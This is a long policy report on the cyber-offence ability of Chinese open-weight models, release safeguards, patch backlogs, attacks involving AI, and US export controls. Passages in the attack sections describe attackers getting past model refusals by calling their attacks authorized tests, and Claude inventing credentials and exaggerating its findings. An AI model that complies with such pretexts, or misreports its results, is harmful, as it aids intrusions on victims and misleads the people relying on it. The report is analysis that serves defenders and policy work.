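Developers therefore look for other ways to earn money. Moonshot sells memberships of up to $199 a month for its Kimi apps and offers a faster version of K3.1 Pro. It also launches models on its own service before publishing the weights, which made it the only provider of K3 and K3.1 Pro for roughly a week and a half each. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that K3's weights came with a restrictive licence. Such a licence can stop law-abiding companies from competing with Moonshot, but it won't stop criminals such as ransomware gangs from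 using the model.

Outsiders also improve published models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026, developers had put more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. The commission thinks this openness helps Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. But most of those derivatives are probably small models adapted to a single job, and they may do more to make Qwen popular than to improve Alibaba's next flagship model.

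Free weights also hurt competitors. If ten companies can host the same model, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and a closed model of similar quality becomes harder to sell at a premium. The company with the best model has the most to lose, while a company six months behind gives up much less because few foreign customers would have paid a high price for its model anyway. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* similarly argues that open release has let Chinese models catch up in adoption while they generally lag in quality.

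### Prices and users

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Input that the service has recently processed costs 30 cents per million tokens, which matters for agents because they resend their history with each request. An agent that read ten million tokens, 90% of them at the reduced rate, and wrote 200,000 would cost $8.70 to run.

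The amount customers save by using Chinese models instead of American ones varies a lot. On the tasks AISI used to compare costs, GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model, was 60% cheaper than the Claude model it matched, while the slightly weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro was 98% cheaper than the American model it matched.

Adoption has grown quickly. Sequoia cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A Stanford University analysis, summarized in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, found a 63% share for all Chinese models. Qwen's share can't be larger than the share for all Chinese models, so either the share rose between the two counts or they used different methods.

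Both figures leave out closed models, so neither is a share of the whole AI market. They count developers who adapt a model rather than people who use one. They also predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they are weak evidence of who runs the models that are best at hacking.

Evidence about particular users is less complete. Sequoia says that most American AI start-ups "seem to be using" Chinese open weights somewhere in their products. It gives no count, but a venture capital firm knows the workings of many start-ups. The newsletter Memorandum quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, as telling Bloomberg that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Singapore's national AI programme relies on Qwen, and Huawei distributes DeepSeek's models in Africa, according to The Decoder. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports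 that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 came out.

### American developers learn from Chinese models too

Thinking Machines, an American start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training.

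Thinking Machines' *Training Data Documentation* confirms in general terms that the company trains on synthetic data, meaning text written by models. Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, which draws on the company's release, gives more detail about Kimi's role. Thinking Machines did the initial training itself, on 45 trillion tokens. It then fine-tuned Inkling on answers from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, and spent most of the remaining compute on reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at practice tasks.

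Nathan Lambert describes Chinese developers using much the same method, training a model first on a teacher model's answers and then on its own attempts during post-training. The legal position is different, as Sequoia notes, because Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from Kimi, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of GPT and Claude.

Sequoia suspects that American models' skills are reaching American start-ups through China. Chinese developers allegedly distil American models without permission and publish the results, and American start-ups then lawfully train on those. US security agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling American models since at least mid-2025, so some of Inkling's ability may come from Claude or GPT through Kimi, though nobody has shown how much. Sequoia proposes that American labs sell approved companies the right to train on their models' answers,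 perhaps with a delay and without the most sensitive cyber and biological skills. Sequoia has an interest in this proposal because it invests in start-ups that would like such rights.

### How American labs have responded

American companies have mostly responded to rising cyber capability by tightening access. In August OpenAI slowed development of Astra because it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model in September but limited the most advanced cyber functions to approved users. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the company was still deciding which capabilities to offer widely and which to put behind checks. It also says OpenAI planned to offer Aardvark, an agent that scans code for flaws and proposes patches, free to some non-commercial open-source projects.

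Restrictions on American models can drive defenders to Chinese ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on leading American models hindered its work. Hugging Face was entitled to investigate an attack on itself, but a classifier given only exploit code and server logs may not be able to identify the work as legitimate.

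American labs also hide their models' reasoning to make distillation harder. They compete on price mainly through smaller models, such as OpenAI's mini versions, and still charge a premium for their best ones.

A few American developers also publish weights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the first time it had published weights in almost six years, and the Stanford researchers saw this as a direct response to Chinese competition. Before the release, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could. *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag puzzles to bring out its hacking ability. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level, and this helped OpenAI decide to publish. This is a sensible test for open weights, because anyone who downloads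 a model can train it in the same way.

Inkling and gpt-oss were both well short of the frontier when they were released. American companies have published good models, but they have kept the ones that most worry security agencies closed.

### Z.ai waits two weeks

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI safety organization Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes him from Reuters).

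Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X. It opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. By Z.ai's count, more than 1,000 were critical or high in severity. It also offered to scan the code of other projects.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's "emergent cyber capability" grew as the company scaled up post-training. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. Both could be true if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and was surprised by how much better it became at exploiting them, where the card reports the largest gains. Even so, a developer that trains a model to find thousands of flaws should expect it to learn something about exploiting them.

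The two-week delay probably did Z.ai very little harm. In July, Moonshot had planned to wait eleven days before releasing K3's weights and gave no safety reason, so Z.ai's wait was only slightly longer than a competitor's ordinary launch schedule. It was longer than the three days Z.ai had taken with GLM-5.2, and it gave partners time to test the model and report serious flaws. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

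### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to weaken the model itself, which may be a more lasting measure. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes in detail the section on hacking in the model's launch post.

Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily with more post-training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

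It then measured the effect with an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs many websites. The model gets the source code, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task to make the program run commands of the model's choice with the usual protections on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for two other models on the same test.

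| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

Extra post-training raised the unfiltered model's score to 57 points above K3's, and filtering lowered it by less than ten points. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3.

The loss looks smaller still for an attacker who can try again. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the unfiltered model would succeed in about 54% of attempts and the filtered model that was released in about 43%. The filtered model would then need between four and five attempts to match the unfiltered model's success rate in three. This is only a rough guide, because real tasks differ in difficulty and the filtered model may never solve some of them. But if a successful attack costs tens of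 dollars, needing one or two more attempts won't deter many people.

Filtering has an advantage over trained refusals, because anyone who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model. Teaching it isn't very hard either, since practice material is plentiful and K3.1 Pro already succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work well. OpenAI tested such retraining on gpt-oss. Maier describes no comparable test of K3.1 Pro, and without one nobody can say how long the effect of the filtering would last.

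AISI later found that K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks. This doesn't settle whether the filtering worked, because Moonshot published only the filtered version and AISI could not compare it with the unfiltered one. Network attacks also depend heavily on planning, persistence and everyday computer use, which Moonshot kept training. Still, the result would be a failure for a company that wanted to publish a model with little hacking ability. AISI also met no refusals, so anyone with access to the filtered model could use its remaining hacking ability just by asking.

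Moonshot had the more limited aim of not publishing weights that would advance the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is plausible for exploit-building, which AISI didn't test. On AISI's ranges, K3.1 Pro matched a model from June, so it did not advance the absolute frontier there either.

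Moonshot's rule uses closed models as the baseline. Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 to the public for months, but with safeguards that blocked most hacking. The public had therefore never had access to the hacking ability that Moonshot was comparing its model with. A developer could follow Moonshot's rule and still publish every level of hacking ability a few months after American developers reached it.

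Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a stricter test. The company asked mainly whether publishing Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and it considers staying behind the frontier important but insufficient. K3.1 Pro's results on this test are mixed. It scored below V4.1-Flash, another open model, on Moonshot's exploit test, so it added little that people couldn't already download. But it was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on AISI's ranges, which is the kind of added risk the test is meant to detect.

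DeepSeek's score also shows why one company's restraint may not achieve much. If Moonshot had filtered its model down to K3's 33%, an attacker could have used V4.1-Flash instead.

### Beijing's debate

The Chinese government has reasons both to encourage open models and to restrict them. Officials met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. American models such as Mythos had added to their concern, but protecting Chinese technology from foreigners seems to have mattered at least as much as preventing cyberattacks.

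That same week, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the South China Morning Post that China "may make the same calculation as the US" and decide such models are too dangerous to release, especially openly (Shen (2026)).

Nine days later, in a speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of publication. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noting that Xi next spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese regulation routinely demands both development and security, and Webster argued in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

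The government came closest to a decision on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the draft covers 40 technologies and would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Of the 40, 23 are in AI and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine, which suggests that the government wants to protect Chinese industry as well as prevent misuse.

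The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict AI tools that help discover vulnerabilities. It would cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but exempt access through an online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That exemption makes sense for safety, because a company can monitor the users of its service and cut them off. It also suits a government that wants foreign customers for Chinese AI without handing over the technology.

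The effect on open weights depends on whether a general-purpose model counts as a tool for discovering vulnerabilities. On a broad reading, K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 would both need a licence, and so would almost any model that is very good at programming.

So far the government seems to prefer a narrow reading. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that companies must register certain exports in advance until the ministries complete the list. Within a week of the proposal, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account added that AI companies could continue to commercialize their work "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas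 use*, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had beaten K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test, so if the authorities considered hacking skill, it evidently didn't keep them from registering DeepSeek. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

Beijing could use registration to refuse future models, but the weights already published would stay in circulation. Sequoia expects that Western products built on Chinese models would then keep working but gradually fall behind. Attackers who rely on the same models could likewise keep running K3.1 Pro on their servers, but would have no successor to download.

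## Does a lag of a few months protect anyone?

A lag of a few months does protect some organizations, mostly those that write their own software or install updates quickly. Seven months after Anthropic first announced restricted access for defenders in April 2026, open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many other organizations install patches so slowly that a few extra months would make little difference.

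In July AISI made the case for the lag, describing it as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to act before anyone can download a similar model without the safeguards. In December AISI described the lag more modestly, as "advance notice". Even a hospital that never gets access to Mythos can use advance notice, because it can learn in June roughly what capabilities criminals may have in November.

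### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

An early-access programme protects people only after defenders have completed four steps. A trusted organization uses the restricted model to search code for flaws. A person then checks whether each flaw is real and how serious it is. The software's maintainers write and release a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs it.

| Step | Time it takes |
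|---|---|
| A model finds the flaw | Often less than a day |
| A person confirms it | Unclear, but thousands of findings are waiting |
| The maintainers release a patch | Two weeks on average for serious flaws |
| Organizations install it | 43 days at the median |

The two-week figure is Anthropic's, from May. The 43 days come from Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which IT Brew's *By the numbers* summarizes. If nobody has to wait for confirmation, the process takes about eight weeks. Maintainers may take longer, since researchers normally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days after finding it. If maintainers use all 90 days, the process takes 19 weeks, or a little over four months. In theory, then, a lag of four to seven months is long enough.

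Both figures are probably too optimistic. When Anthropic published its two-week average, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average presumably leaves out the slow cases. Verizon's figure covers flaws on an official US list of those that attackers are already using. Organizations have the most reason to fix these flaws, yet CPO Magazine (2026) reports that they patched only 26% of them. Verizon's data also end in October 2025, before the strongest hacking models existed. By then the median organization had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11 a year earlier.

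A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Verizon says AI has cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to "mere hours". An organization that takes 43 days to install a patch may be exposed for nearly all of that time. The lag protects that organization only if the exploit is too hard for the models attackers can already get to produce. So a programme that produces thousands of patches can make slow organizations less safe for a while, and Anthropic acknowledges that this interim period "presents new risks".

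In May 2025 the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted a growing divide between organizations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind. The patching figures suggest that early access could widen this divide, because the organizations that benefit most already patched quickly.

### What early access has achieved

About a month into Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Since Firefox normally updates itself, most of its users would have got those fixes without doing anything.

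Governments have benefited too. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the British government was using frontier models to find flaws that "would have taken weeks or months to find", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Plushcap's summary of the company's announcement. These organizations had less time to prepare than the first 50.

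OpenAI's comparable programme gave vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June the company made this model more permissive, and it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, Axios reports. But OpenAI also shortened the head start that Glasswing was meant to provide by putting the ordinary GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Axios wrote in May that this head start was disappearing faster than expected. That is true of the capability, but attackers still had to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards.

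The results for open-source software are much less impressive. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the count for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which makes a comparison possible.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
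| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

The second date is almost exactly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and falls in the month Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The right-hand column therefore approximates the effect of a seven-month lag on open-source software. However, maintainers had less than seven months to fix most of these flaws, because Anthropic reported more than two-thirds of them after 22 May.

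The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and may decide that others don't matter. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

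On the other hand, the table leaves out most of what the models found. By November they had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, about 28,000 of which nobody had reviewed or reported. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws that maintainers would choose not to fix, but Anthropic says that many are real and that it lacks the capacity to report them.

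Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found about five months into the project that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic has reasonable grounds for withholding details of unpatched flaws, but that doesn't explain why its totals disagree. Even the higher figure was small compared with the number of reports.

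Patching is limited by the number of people available to do it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November with help from Mythos. Access to the most restricted model therefore seems to matter less than having staff who can change the code.

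An attacker with an equally good open-weight model would still have to find the same flaws. Others clearly do find the same flaws as Anthropic at least sometimes, since Garrity counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### The Five Eyes warning and the 2027 forecast

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

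Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking models away from malicious people, and argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. The statement doesn't go that far. It mentions neither open-weight models nor China, and its advice would make sense even if every dangerous model stayed closed. Uren's conclusion was also premature in June, when GLM-5.2 was still far worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

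The NCSC has since made a more specific forecast, which AISI cited in December. Martin reports that the agency considers the abilities of today's best closed models "likely to become available" in open-weight models during 2027. British intelligence assessments normally use "likely" for a probability of about 55% to 75%. If the NCSC meant it in that sense, it saw a chance of about 25% to 45% that this won't happen in 2027.

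OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so AISI's lag of four to seven months suggests that an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. For the closed models released in November, the same lag gives March to June. Even a lag of more than a year would put an equal of Astra within the NCSC's forecast period. The main reasons for doubt are that Chinese developers may be slowed by restrictions on chips and distillation, and may stop publishing their best models.

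An organization can do quite a lot in a few months, such as turning on stronger login checks or disconnecting machines that don't need to be online, but it can't replace everything. A water company that began a two-year replacement of its old control systems in December 2026 would finish a year and a half after June 2027.

In November the NCSC said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out (*UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, The Straits Times, 2026). That threat depends much less on open weights, because a large state has other ways to get the capability it needs.

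### Criminals and states

China's state hackers were effective long before they could use AI agents. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of a scanning platform and a relay network built by a Chinese contractor group. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how the group operated from 2018 for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The group's targets included NASA and the US Senate. Human engineers had already automated the kind of scanning that people now worry AI will do.

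States can use closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators claimed to be doing legitimate security testing and divided the work into tasks that looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The group got into a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes invented credentials or exaggerated what it had found, so the operators had to check its results.

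This case suggests that states can use a capability even when the model's weights are private. But Anthropic noticed the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. It could not do any of this if a group ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A state might therefore prefer an open-weight model for secrecy, even if a closed one were better at hacking. Chinese agencies might also be able to ask a Chinese developer for a model before its release, in which case their wait would be shorter than the lag until publication.

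Criminals probably gain more from published weights, because they have less money and fewer skilled people. They can also misuse closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. But criminals who use closed models risk losing their accounts mid-attack and have to keep finding ways around the filters. An open-weight model that doesn't refuse removes both problems at little cost.

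Smaller states with no AI industry are in a similar position to criminals. NCSC's 2025 forecast called it highly likely that AI tools would spread intrusion capability to more states and non-state groups. For those that already have the capability, AI probably mainly increases how much they can do. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

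### Recorded attacks with open-weight models

Few public cases involve an open-weight model, and the evidence is often weak about which model the attackers used.

| Attack | Model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malware sent to Ukrainian government bodies, July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight | Strong for the model, moderate for the attackers |
| Intrusion into Taiwanese government systems, July 2026 | Unknown | Strong that AI agents took part, none for the model |
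| Larger volume of attacks by Chinese state-linked groups, reported August 2026 | DeepSeek and other open models | One security company's account |

Ukraine's computer emergency team reported the first case. The malware used a Qwen model to write simple commands for collecting files and information from the infected machine. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contained its name, and they linked the attack to a Russian military intelligence group with moderate confidence. A competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so the attackers didn't have the privacy of running the open weights on their own machines.

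The intrusion in Taiwan was much more ambitious. According to Lee, the Israeli security company Dream found that over four days in early July, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream called it the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was behind it.

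Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. News reports called the attack tool open-source, but the term referred to the two agent frameworks around the model, which can also run closed models. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorized test. That doesn't identify the model either, because the group that used Claude in 2025 had told a similar lie, and Chinese open-weight models also refuse some openly malicious requests.

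The third case has the clearest connection to Chinese models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, told Bloomberg that state-linked Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks after using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. Its chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". TeamT5 follows these groups closely, but other changes could have contributed to the increase. The groups could also have used DeepSeek through its online service, in which case the published weights made no difference.

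None of these cases shows that an open-weight model enabled an attack its users couldn't otherwise have carried out. That is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks are hard to detect. Lee points out that the companies behind Chinese models, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, don't report criminal use of their products. When attackers run a model on their own hardware, the developer may not know about it. The record therefore overstates how common misuse of closed models is relative to misuse of open-weight ones. It is also too early to expect cases involving Kimi K3.1 Pro.

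### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI have not approved can also use open-weight models. A regional hospital can run one against its own network and see roughly what a criminal with the same model would find. An open-source security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to understand where threats are heading. He worried that restrictions on American models would leave defenders with fewer ways to do this as Chinese models improve.

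According to the same article, researchers without Mythos can already find many of the bugs it finds. This slightly weakens the case for open models, because defenders had alternatives, but it also weakens the case for restricting Mythos.

The larger difficulty is that attackers and defenders get a published model on the same day. An attacker needs one working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, wait for a patch and install it, which takes about eight weeks even in the good case above. Publication is therefore likely to favour attackers at first, even if defenders gain as much from the model over several years. A hospital without security staff may never benefit, because it has nobody to run the tests and act on the results.

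### What can still reduce the risk

Before publishing a model, a developer can test what it can do after attackers retrain it, remove hacking material from the training data, or delay the release. AISI thinks several of these measures together could reduce the risk meaningfully, though none guarantees safety. A delay works best if defenders can use the model in the meantime. Z.ai gave partners early access to GLM-5.3, but its two-week delay was a quarter of those eight weeks. A delay of two or three months would give more people time to install patches. It would help even more if the developer paid people to check the model's findings before reporting them to maintainers.

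After the weights are published, most users of the largest models still have to rent hardware to run them. Companies that host these models can watch for attacks and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model would. Hugging Face could have cut off the malware in Ukraine this way. Hosting companies cannot stop a gang or government that runs a model on its own chips.

Most of what remains is ordinary security work. In their June statement, published by NSA and its partners, the Five Eyes agencies recommended five things:

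- reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach
- install patches faster
- replace or isolate old systems that no longer get updates
- limit who can log in to important systems, and check them properly
- rehearse the response to a break-in

The agencies admit that these measures aren't new. Except for faster patching, they don't depend on a fix being ready in time. An attacker can't directly reach a vulnerable server that a company has taken off the internet, even if nobody ever patches it. A stolen password is less useful when the account has a second login check. Anthropic makes the same argument for basic controls, and advises software makers to be more persistent with customers who are still running versions with known flaws.

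Maintainers also need help processing bug reports, and Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to provide it. This may do more good than finding more flaws, because thousands of confirmed ones are still unreported.

AISI's tests suggest that good basic security works against today's open-weight models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro never got into Zero Energy, the hardest of the simulated networks. But OpenAI's newest models did get in, so a network built that well may be safe only until an open-weight model catches up.

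## What do governments control: weights, access, outputs or chips?

In early December 2026 the United States was enforcing export controls on advanced chips, but no controls on model weights, access to models or training on their outputs. It had dropped a rule on weights in May 2025, four months after publishing it, and its order restricting access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had lasted 18 days. Its campaign against unauthorized training on model outputs, known as distillation, had produced a memo, a diplomatic message, bills and threats.

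US export control law requires companies to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might try to control: an AI model's weights, its dangerous outputs and any use of it at all. He thinks the law fits weights best, because they are the technology itself.

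| Target | Measure | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Licence to send the most advanced closed weights abroad | Export control rule, January 2025 | BIS never enforced it and deleted it on 19 November |
| Access | Licence for any foreigner to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Letter to Anthropic under export control law, June 2026 | Commerce lifted it on 30 June |
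| Outputs | Information-sharing, diplomacy and possible penalties for distillation | White House memo, a bill and existing sanctions law | A House committee approved the bill in April; sanctions remain a threat |
| Chinese models in the United States | Ban or restrictions | Unsettled | Proposals only |
| Chips | Licence to supply chips to Chinese companies or to foreign data centres that serve them | Export control rules, most recently November 2026 | In force |

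### The weights rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. Most of the rule was about chips, but it also created 4E091, the first control category for weights. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that the category covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting both initial and later training. Sending their weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally approve exports to 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them elsewhere.

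The rule exempted published weights, because export control law doesn't cover published technology. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a company published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. A company that kept training the published model in private would need a licence only after adding more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the original number.

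A large enough Chinese release could therefore have freed American weights from control, even if the American model was much better at hacking. Two models trained with the same number of computing operations can differ a lot in skill.

The rule also covered weights produced abroad with controlled American chips. On paper, a Beijing company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to sell the weights to a customer in Indonesia, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

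The security conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) might have done more to prevent theft than its licences. Companies authorized to run large data centres abroad had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. A connection fast enough to leak all the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed service. For a 1.5-terabyte model, that speed is about 95 kilobytes a second, slower than most home internet connections. The companies could still let customers use a model over the internet, so the rule restricted copies of the weights but not ordinary use.

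On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). BIS did not remove the text until 19 November 2026, when it deleted most of the rule, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

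### The order to keep foreigners off Mythos and Fable

On the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after launching Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Using a model in California can count as an export because of a doctrine called the deemed export. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as sending it to that person's home country. For example, a chip company that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in Texas has exported them to India. (Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreigners for this purpose.)

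Commerce's theory depends on whether answering a prompt "releases" the model's technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, since a user sees the answer but never the weights, design or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. It also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought BIS lacked this power. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

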